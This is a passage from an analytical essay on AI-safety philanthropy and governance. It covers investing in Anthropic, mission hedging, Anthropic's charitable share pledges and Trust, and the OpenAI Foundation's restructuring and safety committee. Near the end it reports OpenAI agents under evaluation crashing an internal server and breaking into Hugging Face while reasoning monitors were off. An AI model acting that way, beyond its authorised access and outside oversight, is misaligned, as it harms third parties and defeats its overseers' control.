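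There is less evidence for Ellen's second objection. Both Tallinn and Moskovitz have publicly criticised frontier companies, and Moskovitz named Anthropic. But outsiders cannot count the criticisms that investors kept to themselves. As an easy remedy, Ellen suggests that investors publish their doubts about a company before they buy its shares. Prospective employees could then weigh those doubts, and the company's leaders would find them harder to ignore.

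Tallinn agrees that the safety work he paid for may not have made up for the AI progress and rivalry his investments encouraged. He calls this doubt about whether the overall effect is good or bad "sign uncertainty", and says it comes up regularly when his fund debates grants. If the overall effect could be bad, a bigger return on the shares does not settle whether he should have bought them.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought increased the risk of catastrophe. He also worried that a stake would bias what he thought and said about the company.

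Tallinn offered a more theoretical argument for Dai's choice, based on functional decision theory, which says people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the way they do. This makes "someone else would have invested anyway" a weaker excuse, because some of those other people are asking themselves the same question. Dai declined this support, saying he was very confused about how to apply such theories in practice and suspected that human decisions are too dissimilar for the argument to work. He had based his choice on ordinary concerns about honesty and harm.

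When someone later pointed out that the investment would have grown about 350-fold, Dai said he did not regret passing it up. He finds it hard to identify people or projects he can be confident will not do more harm than good, and he often regretted his past attempts to direct resources to others. He said that investing in Anthropic to fund good causes would be justified only if the giving were at least "clearly net positive". This may be his main disagreement with Tallinn, whose policy depends on safety grants doing enough good to outweigh whatever harm the investment does. Dai doubts that anyone can reliably choose such grants.

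### Mission hedging

Tallinn's third premise resembles mission hedging, an idea from the economics of charitable endowments. A donor who does this holds assets that gain value when the donor's cause most needs money. *Mission insurance* (2019), an article from the American Economic Association, gives the example of an anti-smoking foundation that buys tobacco shares. If the tobacco company wins weaker advertising laws, its share price rises and the foundation has more money to fight smoking. The shares lose value if the company collapses, but the foundation then no longer needs the money.

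Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, set out the first formal model. A foundation invests its endowment, and then a shock changes both the returns on its shares and the amount of some harmful activity. The foundation spends whatever it now has on reducing the harm, and it wants as little harm as possible to remain. Let V be the value of one extra dollar to the foundation once the shock has happened. If the endowment is 1, then moving a little of it from one share to another changes the foundation's expected success at this rate:

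> E[V] × (difference in expected return) + (difference in beta) × Cov(V, market return above the safe rate) + Cov(V, difference in firm-specific return)

E means an average over possible outcomes, Cov (covariance) measures how much two things rise and fall together, and beta measures how strongly a share moves with the whole market. Ordinary investors diversify to get rid of firm-specific risk, but the last term shows why a foundation might want some of it. If a company does well when an extra dollar does the most good, its shares are worth more to the foundation than their average return suggests.

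Suppose that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that a dollar of safety funding is worth three times as much if progress is fast, because there is more danger and less time. A donor can hold an index fund that pays $200 in either case, or AI shares that pay $350 if progress is fast and $50 if it is slow.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a safety dollar | 3 | 1 | 2 |
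| Index fund: payout | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| AI shares: payout | 350 | 50 | 200 |
| Index fund: value of the giving | 600 | 200 | 400 |
| AI shares: value of the giving | 1,050 | 50 | 550 |

Both investments pay 200 on average, but the AI shares produce giving worth 550 instead of 400. The gain of 150 is the covariance between the payout and the value of a dollar. The donor does not need to beat the market or influence the company, and can even think that the company should not exist.

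However, the table assumes that buying the shares has no effect on AI progress. Suppose the investment raises the chance of fast progress from 50% to 51%. The shares then pay off slightly more often, so the expected value of the giving rises to 560, which is 160 more than with the index fund. But fast progress is also worse for the world. If it is worse by 16,000 of the same units, the extra percentage point does 160 units of expected harm, which cancels the advantage. If it is worse by twice as much, an increase of about half a percentage point would be enough. A loss of 16,000 is only 80 times the donor's average payout, and people who think AI could kill everyone would put the loss far higher. For them, even a tiny acceleration could outweigh the benefits of the hedge.

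So much depends on whether buying shares speeds a company up. Roth Tran reviewed research on ordinary share trading, where the money goes to the previous owner, and found little sign of an effect at the scale she had in mind. One model she cites implies that environmentally minded investors would need to account for at least 20% of the investment in a polluting company before it cleaned up. Joining the S&P 500, which brings in many new buyers, raises a share's price by up to 3%.

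This is reassuring about someone who holds Anthropic shares today, but much less so about the people who bought them in 2021, because their money went straight to the company. Tallinn's defence of that purchase depends on his claim that others would have supplied the money. Keeping or selling the shares now has much less effect on how fast Anthropic develops AI.

Safety money also may not be worth more when AI progress is fast. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, an essay that drew on data up to early 2022, points out that rapid progress might leave too little time for research to succeed, in which case an extra dollar would do less good. If the two values in the table are swapped, so that a dollar is worth 1 in the fast case and 3 in the slow one, the AI shares produce giving worth 250 and the index fund still produces 400.

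The essay's other objection is that shares track AI progress poorly. It estimated a correlation of at most 0.3 for a simple basket of AI shares, where 1 would be a perfect match. Semiconductor shares had correlations of 0.17, 0.33 and 0.52 with three measures of AI progress, compared with 0.15, 0.20 and 0.50 for the S&P 500, so buying chip makers added little. Under most of the assumptions tested, a diversified portfolio that used borrowed money did better than a hedge. These estimates are dated, because in 2022 investors could mostly buy AI only as a small part of companies like Google. Anthropic's shares are probably a better hedge, but their price also depends on whether Anthropic beats its competitors. If Anthropic is more careful than they are, safety donors may have less to do in the futures where it wins.

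Mission hedging also works less well when many donors do it at once. If AI progress is fast and Anthropic's shares soar, Tallinn will have more to give, but so will the founders, many employees and the company's own fund. They will make the best grants first, so the value of an extra dollar in the fast case will fall below 3. In the example, the AI shares stay ahead of the index fund only while that value is above 1. In 2021 hardly any charitable money depended on Anthropic's success, but now hundreds of billions of dollars could. The argument for holding the shares as a hedge has therefore probably weakened, and donors who already own a lot of them have more reason to diversify.

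Roth Tran also briefly suggests that a foundation's staff may put less effort into fighting a company if their salaries come from an endowment that rises and falls with that company's shares. Staff at a grantmaker that relies on Anthropic shares would have the same reason to go easy on Anthropic, even if they owned no shares themselves.

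## Who controls the money promised by Anthropic and its founders?

Anthropic's listing put a market price on three separate promises of company shares. Anthropic has committed 5% of its stock to its Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged their own shares, which the company matches. The seven founders say they will give away 80% of what they own. Different people control each of these sums, although press estimates often add some of them together. Nobody has publicly reserved any of the money for AI safety.

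Anthropic (2026) priced the shares at $83 on 18 November. They closed at $97.17, $88.91 and $87.64 on the first three days of trading, according to Canelakes. (That makes the second day's fall 8.5%, not the 13% that Faisal reported.)

| Promise | Shares | At $83, the offer price | At $87.64, the close on 23 November | At $41.50, half the offer price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70bn | $74bn | $35bn |
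| Employees' own pledges | About 240 million | $20bn | $21bn | $10bn |
| Company match on those pledges | About 560 million | $46bn | $49bn | $23bn |
| Founders' pledge | About 1,350 million | $112bn | $118bn | $56bn |
| Total | About 3 billion | $248bn | $262bn | $124bn |

The founders' figure of about $112 billion is easy to check. Seven founders with about 240 million shares each own roughly 1.69 billion shares, and 80% of that is 1.35 billion shares, valued at $83 each. The employee figures are much rougher. They come from converting the TechCrunch estimate of pledges and matches, which assumed about $95 a share, into numbers of shares.

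The total is about a sixth of the company. Even at half the offer price, it would be worth around 70 times what funders are likely to commit to AI safety in 2026. Very little of it has reached a charity so far.

### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic has already transferred the fund's 846.8 million shares, according to Canelakes. But the recipient is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns, so the shares have not left Anthropic's control as they would have if given to an outside charity.

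A state attorney general can step in when managers misuse a charity's assets. A private foundation must also pay out a minimum amount each year and list its grants in a public tax return. None of this normally applies to an LLC owned by a business. The owner can usually rewrite the LLC's rules or close it, and Anthropic has announced no safeguard against either.

By default, Anthropic's board and the managers under it decide what the fund does. The company has promised more detail about governance in the coming months but has given no timetable for grants. The one clear limit it has set is that the fund's shares will not be used for lobbying or political giving. (Anthropic makes political donations separately.) This limit is a promise by the fund's owner that outsiders probably could not enforce.

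Faisal reports that the fund holds Class N shares, which generally carry no votes, so the fund gives nobody extra votes. However, these shares usually turn into voting shares when they pass to an unaffiliated owner. A charity might therefore gain votes if the fund gave it shares rather than cash.

The board has the option to add 2% of the company to the fund for each 50% rise in value, so the first such rise could more than double the fund's value. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offer price, which would put the first increase at $124.50 a share. At that price the fund's present shares would be worth about $105 billion, and another 2% of roughly 18 billion shares would add $45 billion, for a total of $150 billion.

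The share price that would trigger the second increase is less clear. If the threshold rises by half of the original $83 each time, the second increase comes at $166. If it rises by 50% of the previous threshold each time, the second increase comes at about $187. At a share price of $166, the fund would be worth about $260 billion on the first reading and about $200 billion on the second. The board can also decline to add anything, so these figures are upper limits under the announced formula, not forecasts.

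This design lets the public share more of the gains if Anthropic becomes enormously valuable. It also gives the people running the fund a strong reason to want a higher share price, which creates a conflict of interest if they consider a grant that might lower it.

Anthropic has described the recipients in broad terms. It has mentioned large donations to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers who lose out because of AI. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), the fund will support nonprofits, communities and research into AI's economic impact. Faisal calls a $200 million programme on AI and jobs the fund's first commitment, but when Anthropic announced the fund, it described that money as already committed by the company.

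AI safety research is absent from these examples because Anthropic keeps work with commercial value inside the company. By the same logic, safety work with little commercial value to Anthropic, such as independent criticism of its models, would be a natural use of the fund. The announcement neither excludes such work nor commits the fund to it.

### The employee donation programme

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the donation programme, according to Canelakes. The company gives three shares for each share that longer-serving employees donate, and one for each share that newer employees donate. A longer-serving employee who gives 100 shares at $83 each directs $33,200 to charity, of which the company supplies $24,900. A newer employee who gives the same number would direct $16,600.

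The TechCrunch figures imply an average match of about 2.3 shares for each one pledged, so roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock would belong to people who get the 3-for-1 rate. Pollard puts the workforce at 5,300. If all the pledges came from current staff, the average participant has promised about $7.6 million at the offer price. A small number of early employees probably account for much of the pledged stock.

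Employees choose the charities, even for Anthropic's matching shares. This is unusual because it lets a couple of thousand individuals decide where about $46 billion of company stock goes. Existing shareholders bear the cost, since issuing the new shares slightly reduces their portion of the company. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company showed prospective investors a non-cash expense for its charitable giving.

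The match is the firmest of Anthropic's promises to outside charities. The company filed a written plan for it with its registration statement, and Faisal reports that it has reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September. Employees still have to deliver their own shares, and neither Faisal nor Canelakes reports what happens if someone withdraws a pledge.

Most employees also have to wait to sell their shares. Companies usually bar insiders from selling for a period after a listing, so that heavy selling doesn't push the price down. For most of Anthropic's shareholders, this lockup lasts up to 180 days, until about 17 May 2027, but it could end earlier if the company reports its first-quarter results before then. Pollard reports that for many staff the lockup also covers gifts.

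After that, the money may still take time to reach working charities. Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds, which can hold shares for years. Once an employee puts shares in such a fund, the charity that runs it legally owns them and the employee can't take them back. The employee can only recommend grants, although providers normally follow those recommendations.

None of this money is reserved for AI safety, but there is more reason to expect that some will go to it. Faisal names AI safety research among the likely recipients, along with global health and effective altruism organisations such as GiveWell and Longview Philanthropy. Pollard found that groups working on poverty and wild animals were also preparing for donations. If a tenth of the employees' pledges and matches went to AI safety, the field would receive $6.6 billion at the offer price, nearly four times its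 estimated philanthropic funding in 2026.

### The founders' 80% pledge

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, lists the shares behind the pledge:

| Founder | Shares | 80% of them at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Brown | 244.2 million | $16.2bn |
| Chris Olah | 242.9 million | $16.1bn |
| Jared Kaplan | 242.4 million | $16.1bn |
| Jack Clark | 242.3 million | $16.1bn |
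| Daniela Amodei | 241.4 million | $16.0bn |
| Dario Amodei | 240.6 million | $16.0bn |
| Sam McCandlish | 231.8 million | $15.4bn |

Daniela Amodei's figure includes about 264,500 options and share units that belong to her husband, Holden Karnofsky. The totals also count options at full value, although the founders must pay something to exercise them. Neither changes the result much. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not in the table, and Anthropic does not count him among its co-founders in the filing.

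Each founder decides alone whether and how to give. In the filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and says they are not legally binding. By that account, a founder who kept everything would break a public promise but no legal obligation. The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. They could give directly to charities, or use private foundations and donor-advised funds, which would let them influence spending for decades.

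The founders also have the longest lockup, which lasts up to 365 days from 18 November. It could end earlier, after the third-quarter results for 2027, and some of their shares could become available after about 180 days.

The founders have sold very little so far. Selling stockholders accounted for 23.6 million of the 980 million shares in the offering. Even if all of those shares came from the founders, they sold at most 1.4% of their combined holdings in it, for about $2 billion. They have not given most of their holdings away either.

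Dario Amodei has made one transfer that he cannot easily undo. Lichtenberg reports that 4.6 million of the shares listed under Amodei's name are in donor-advised funds and no longer belong to him. At the offer price they are worth about $380 million, which is about 2% of what he would have to give to meet an 80% pledge.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two irrevocable proxies that let Amodei keep voting shares now held by charitable shareholders. The proxies cover very few votes for a company of Anthropic's size. They matter more because founders could use the same arrangement for the rest of the pledge, giving up the money while keeping the votes.

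The founders have said little about who will receive the money, and what they have said does not point mainly to AI safety. Amodei has written about the danger of concentrated wealth. Pollard reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. Several founders have worked on AI safety for years, so it would be surprising if the field got nothing, but this is a guess based on their interests and much weaker evidence than an earmark. If a tenth of the pledge went to safety, that would be about $11 billion, more than six years of philanthropic funding for the whole field at the 2026 rate.

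### Who governs Anthropic?

Control of the Public Benefit Fund depends on control of Anthropic, which divides its votes among five classes of stock. Anthropic sets them out in its filing:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
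| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to ensure that people without a financial interest in Anthropic choose most of its board. Anthropic originally argued for the Trust on the grounds that company law otherwise pushes directors towards shareholders' financial interests, because only shareholders can elect, remove and sue them, and directors are often paid in shares. The trustees are not allowed to own Anthropic stock directly, so they would not personally lose money if a safety grant hurt the share price.

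The Trust chooses directors but does not run the company. The directors make their own decisions under the duties of a public benefit corporation. If the trustees disliked how the fund was spending its money, their main formal remedy would be to replace directors. The threat of replacement is powerful, but it is poorly suited to influencing a single grant.

The Trust's appointees took several years to become a majority of the board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, reports that Anthropic announced this majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined the board. Kingston answers "Kinda" to the question of whether the Trust really elects a majority.

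Anthropic says the trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Two appointments fit his description, since neither person is known mainly for work on AI risk. Ben Bernanke is an economist who led the US Federal Reserve, and Anthropic presented Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October 2026, as an experimental physicist with expertise in cosmology and measurement. Bernanke does suit a fund concerned with jobs, and Anthropic quoted Daniela Amodei on how he would help it respond to AI's effects on workers.

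The founders' company has most of the remaining power. It can decide ordinary shareholder votes even if every other investor disagrees, and it controls the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. The founders also influence daily decisions, because Dario Amodei is chief executive and sits on the board, which Daniela Amodei chairs.

Giving away their shares would barely weaken this position. Founders stay in the controlling company if they keep at least 2% of the Class A shares they had at the listing, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). A founder who fulfilled the pledge would still have 20%, ten times the minimum. Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep control indefinitely, with the Trust taking over once enough of them have left.

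The Trust's position looks less secure. In June, before the founders had their special share, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust. The founders' 50.1% should now make that very hard if the founders object. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the trustees are independent of outside investors but need the continued consent of the founders and employees. Employees who leave for a competitor lose their Class E stock, as Rijo notes, so they would have no say in such a vote.

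A reasonable defence of this structure is that founders who worry about AI risk may guard the mission better than investors who want higher returns, and that employees could refuse to help them weaken the Trust. This defence depends heavily on the founders and staff keeping those views while their own shares are worth billions.

### Could the money go to Anthropic's critics?

Suppose a nonprofit wants $10 million to campaign for a halt to training more powerful AI models, including Anthropic's. A lawful public education campaign would not obviously fall under the ban on lobbying and political giving, and it could fit Anthropic's stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

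At the Public Benefit Fund, the board could approve a grant to critics or let managers reject it. The Trust has no announced power to approve or veto individual grants, but it could appoint directors who favoured independent criticism. The founders could not simply use their 50.1% to dismiss those directors. Shareholders do not normally vote on grants, but managers who answer to Amodei could stop a proposal before it reached the board. The founders can probably block money for critics more easily than the Trust can secure it.

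Outsiders would have little legal recourse. Delaware law lets shareholders with a large enough holding sue over whether a public benefit corporation's directors have balanced their duties. A charity does not gain that right just by applying for a grant and being rejected, and courts would probably give directors wide discretion. A board could rely on the same discretion to defend a grant to critics, so the law would do little to prevent one.

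The employee programme seems much more promising for critics. Neither the Trust nor the founders' company appears to choose individual recipients, and an employee could recommend the campaign to the charity holding their donor-advised account. If that charity keeps the donor's name private, colleagues may never find out. This secrecy, which critics of donor-advised accounts often complain about, could protect an employee who pays for scrutiny of their own employer. Employees with large remaining stakes might still hesitate, and some will sincerely think a halt is a bad idea.

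A founder could also write the cheque personally, without permission from the Trust or the other six founders, but no one could make them do it. There is no public record of any of the three pools funding a campaign against Anthropic, but this is weak evidence about what will happen later because most of the shares have not been transferred yet.

Anthropic's existing charitable projects are a slightly better guide to its own preferences. The company has promised $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco area, $200 million for work on AI and employment, and $150 million for Claude Corps, which places early-career workers at nonprofits to help them use AI. The $150 million also covers a $10,000 grant and free Claude credits for each of at least 400 host organisations (Fortune, 2026). These projects may do a lot of good. They are also unlikely to cause the company much trouble, and Claude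 Corps introduces hundreds of organisations to Anthropic's product.

### How much are the pledges worth as promises?

One reason to take the pledges seriously is their size. Seven founders have publicly named the same high percentage, and Anthropic repeated it in a filing that regulators and investors would read closely. Billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge, the best-known public promise of this kind, commit only a majority of their wealth, and that pledge isn't legally binding either. Anthropic has also committed about 8% of the company through the fund and the match, far more than most companies going public commit.

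The founders would also find it embarrassing to back out. Journalists can work out what the founders' shares are worth and ask where the money went. About half of the staff have made pledges of their own, and many would presumably resent founders who kept everything. Daniela Amodei also told Fortune that philanthropy is part of how the founders believe the company should be run, a statement that would be hard to disown.

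Critics can reply that the founders are getting credit now for gifts they may make much later, or never. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". The founders can also change the percentage, choose causes that suit Anthropic, or put the shares in foundations they run themselves. The pledge may also make the public more comfortable with seven people holding 50.1% of the votes, even though the gifts would not require them to give up any.

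The founders probably intend to give away a great deal, but it is too early to treat the $112 billion as charitable money. That becomes more reasonable once a founder has irrevocably given the shares to an organisation that someone else controls. The only documented founder transfer that comes close is Amodei's 4.6 million shares, about 0.3% of the combined pledge, but he kept the voting rights.

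That low figure is only weak evidence against the founders, because shares in a private company are hard to give away and the lockup now restricts the founders' shares. Some of those shares may become available around May 2027, and the rest by 18 November 2027. After that, the lockup will no longer explain a delay in giving.

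## Who controls the OpenAI Foundation, and what safety work does it fund?

The OpenAI Foundation already owns the shares that fund its giving, whereas Anthropic's founders could withdraw their pledges. The Foundation is also responsible for controlling OpenAI and stopping it from releasing dangerous models. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can in principle go to court if the Foundation neglects its giving or its oversight of OpenAI. Outsiders have no comparable power over Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund.

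The two jobs can conflict, because nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI. If delaying a model lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation's shares would lose about $1.4 billion, more than it has approved in grants over the past eight months.

### The 2025 restructuring

From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the commercial company directly. Investors could earn profits only up to a cap, and any excess belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI had also promised that the nonprofit would govern any artificial general intelligence (AGI) the company built.

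News broke in September 2024 that Altman planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI published a version of this plan in December. Under it, the company would run itself, and the nonprofit would become a separate charity working on health care, education and science. Press reports put the nonprofit's likely stake in the company at about $30 billion, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates who opposed the change.

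OpenAI backed down in May 2025 after pressure from both attorneys general. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, later announced in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit would keep control and also receive a stake worth over $100 billion. The deal closed on 28 October 2025, and OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out the main changes:

1. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The company became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, with the same mission of making sure AGI benefits all of humanity.
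2. Ordinary shares replaced the capped profits. The Foundation received 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.
3. The Foundation received a warrant, which is a right to more shares later. It pays out after 15 years if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold, and the Foundation gets more shares the further the price is above that level.
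4. The Foundation kept the sole right to appoint the company's directors, through special Class N shares. (Anthropic's Class N shares are quite different and generally carry no votes.)
5. The Safety and Security Committee, which reviews OpenAI's models, remained a committee of the Foundation's board.

Critics disagree with OpenAI about whether the nonprofit got a fair price. Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had held most of the profit rights in a company worth well over $500 billion and ended up with much less.

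Whether the old terms were better for the nonprofit depends on how much money OpenAI eventually produces for its owners. Suppose the total is V dollars, and the old caps would have limited everyone except the nonprofit to a combined C dollars. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received everything above the caps, or V − C. It now receives 0.26V, plus whatever the warrant is worth. If we ignore the warrant, the old terms were better for the nonprofit whenever V is more than about 1.35 times C.

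For example, if the caps added up to $1 trillion and OpenAI produced $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the old terms and $1.3 trillion under the new ones. If OpenAI produced only $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received very little under the old terms and $260 billion under the new ones. So the nonprofit gave up much of what it would have received if OpenAI were extremely successful, in return for a good payout in more ordinary cases. It can also spend some of the money much sooner, which Not For Private Gain accepts is a benefit.

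OpenAI has not disclosed the caps or the full terms of the warrant, so outsiders cannot check whether the trade was fair. OpenAI says the nonprofit's directors took independent financial advice and approved the terms unanimously. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. These reviews offer some reassurance, but neither the directors' advisers nor Moelis appear to have published their calculations.

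### What the attorneys general required

Under Delaware law, Jennings represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. She and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for about 20 commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) contain the terms. Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026. The table combines its findings with later news.

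| Commitment | What is publicly known about compliance |
|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them | It still holds the special shares |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' profits | The rule is in the company's charter; Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" because of its 2026 safety incidents |
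| The Foundation's safety committee can approve or reject the company's actions on safety, and can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk limits | The committee has formally asked for two delays; the contract that defines its powers is not public |
| The committee's chair stays off the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its papers | Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has this role |
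| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board within a year | Paul Christiano joined on these terms in September 2026 |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | Altman is the only executive, but the board itself decides who counts as independent |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge | The agreement is not public, and no staff dedicated to oversight are known |
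| The company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | It had published no report by September 2026 |
| California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or of the company's mission | No event that would require notice is known |

The rule that directors must ignore profit is probably the most important of these, because the law only requires directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation to balance profit against other interests. But OpenAI has not publicly defined what counts as a safety or security issue. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where profit and the mission could also conflict.

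The company must also publish OpenAI's charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first. This promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it may be hard to enforce.

Two details weaken the Foundation's control of the company. First, shareholders with two-thirds of the votes can also dismiss directors, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every ordinary share carries one vote, shareholders other than the Foundation had 74% of the votes at closing. To dismiss a director without the Foundation, they would need about nine in ten of those votes, including Microsoft's. This seems unlikely, but a director who kept blocking profitable products might worry about it. Second, the Foundation's board can choose to give up the special shares.

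California's agreement gives its attorney general some power over OpenAI. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's consent, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute. The Foundation must also pay for experts that Bonta hires to review major transactions. Jennings said the deal "requires primacy for safety and security" and that both offices would hold OpenAI to it. But the two offices relied on information from OpenAI when they agreed not to object. They also learn about the company partly through private meetings with its leaders, so the public cannot tell how hard either office is pressing it.

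### Nine directors on both boards

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation had eight directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. In July 2026 David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards. Not For Private Gain notes that each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

The main change since then came on 9 September, when the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would join its board and the safety committee. Like Kolter, he can attend the company's board meetings but not vote. If nobody has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now also sit on the company's board. Taylor chairs both boards, and Altman sits on both.

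Christiano's appointment came about seven weeks before the one-year deadline. It clearly meets Delaware's condition, which requires two directors who are not on the company's board. Under California's wording, one "current" director besides Kolter must serve only on the Foundation's board. Read literally, "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, which Christiano was not. There is no sign that Bonta's office reads it this way.

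OpenAI says the overlap between the boards avoids "fragmented governance" and helps the mission and commercial success advance together. Shared directors know the company well, and two boards hostile to each other could slow urgent safety decisions. But the Foundation's main power is to replace the company's directors, and nine people would mostly be using that power on themselves and their colleagues. The attorneys general responded by requiring yearly training on directors' separate duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer helps provide.

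Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not respond when the news site CalMatters asked how it would protect the Foundation's independence.

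Christiano's appointment is the strongest evidence so far that the Foundation wants some independent judgment. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, later founded the Alignment Research Center, and says he owns no OpenAI shares. He wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

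Critics doubt that Christiano can stay frank in this position. One commenter, who had also worked with OpenAI, resigned from the AI safety research centre Constellation over the appointment. The commenter argued that AI companies had already captured much of the safety community, and that Christiano's new role committed him to not discussing OpenAI honestly. Another replied that it may be useful for some thoughtful people to join powerful institutions, even if they can no longer speak freely in public, as long as others stay independent.

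Christiano confirmed in the same discussion that when he left OpenAI he signed its standard agreement restricting former employees' criticism, and that he had never addressed this publicly. This raises some doubt about how openly he would object in future, although one commenter who shared that concern found his explanation fairly reasonable. Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. Because of the conflict of interest, he will take no part in its decisions involving OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations, so the government will lose some of the expertise that OpenAI gains.

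### What has the safety committee done?

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. He said it had also caused delays by requesting more information before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back. This is sworn evidence that the nonprofit has slowed the company down, so Weissman's description now looks too strong. The evidence would be more persuasive if outsiders knew which models the committee delayed, for how long and why.

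The breach of Hugging Face two months later was a harder test. Not For Private Gain's review draws its timeline largely from OpenAI's disclosures. On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity by its agents to an evaluation, but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. Agents then broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. The monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

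Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings. Its formal powers could hardly have helped if it had not, but if it had, its members presumably judged that the tests could continue. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation. In August the company also promised new safeguards and an update to its main safety policy, which it had last revised in April 2025.

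The breach also shows a possible gap in the committee's role. Its best-known power is to halt a release, but these models were still in testing. A commenter on Christiano's statement objected that most of the danger comes from training models and running them internally. The California agreement gives the committee oversight of "model development and deployment", so its authority may well extend to internal tests, though how far depends on the unpublished contract.

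Staffing may matter as much as legal authority. The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that they have employees of their own to examine what the company reports to them. By September 2026 the Foundation had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive. At the Musk trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That description leaves out the nonprofit's job of checking the company's safety decisions, though Taylor was answering a question about research staff and may not have meant to play down the committee.

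Kolter and Christiano are the only Foundation directors who do not also sit on the company's board, so every other member of the committee must sit on both. Not For Private Gain also raises concerns about the warrant. The Foundation gets the extra shares only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold within 15 years, which would make the company worth roughly $5 trillion, based on its value when the deal closed. This gives the Foundation a financial reason to favour speed. Committee members have a duty to consider only the mission, which forbids them from acting on that reason, but a court would find it hard to tell whether they had.

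### Where the money has gone

The New York Times obtained the Foundation's tax filing for 2025 and reported on it in December 2026. The Foundation held $140.2 billion of OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion of rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

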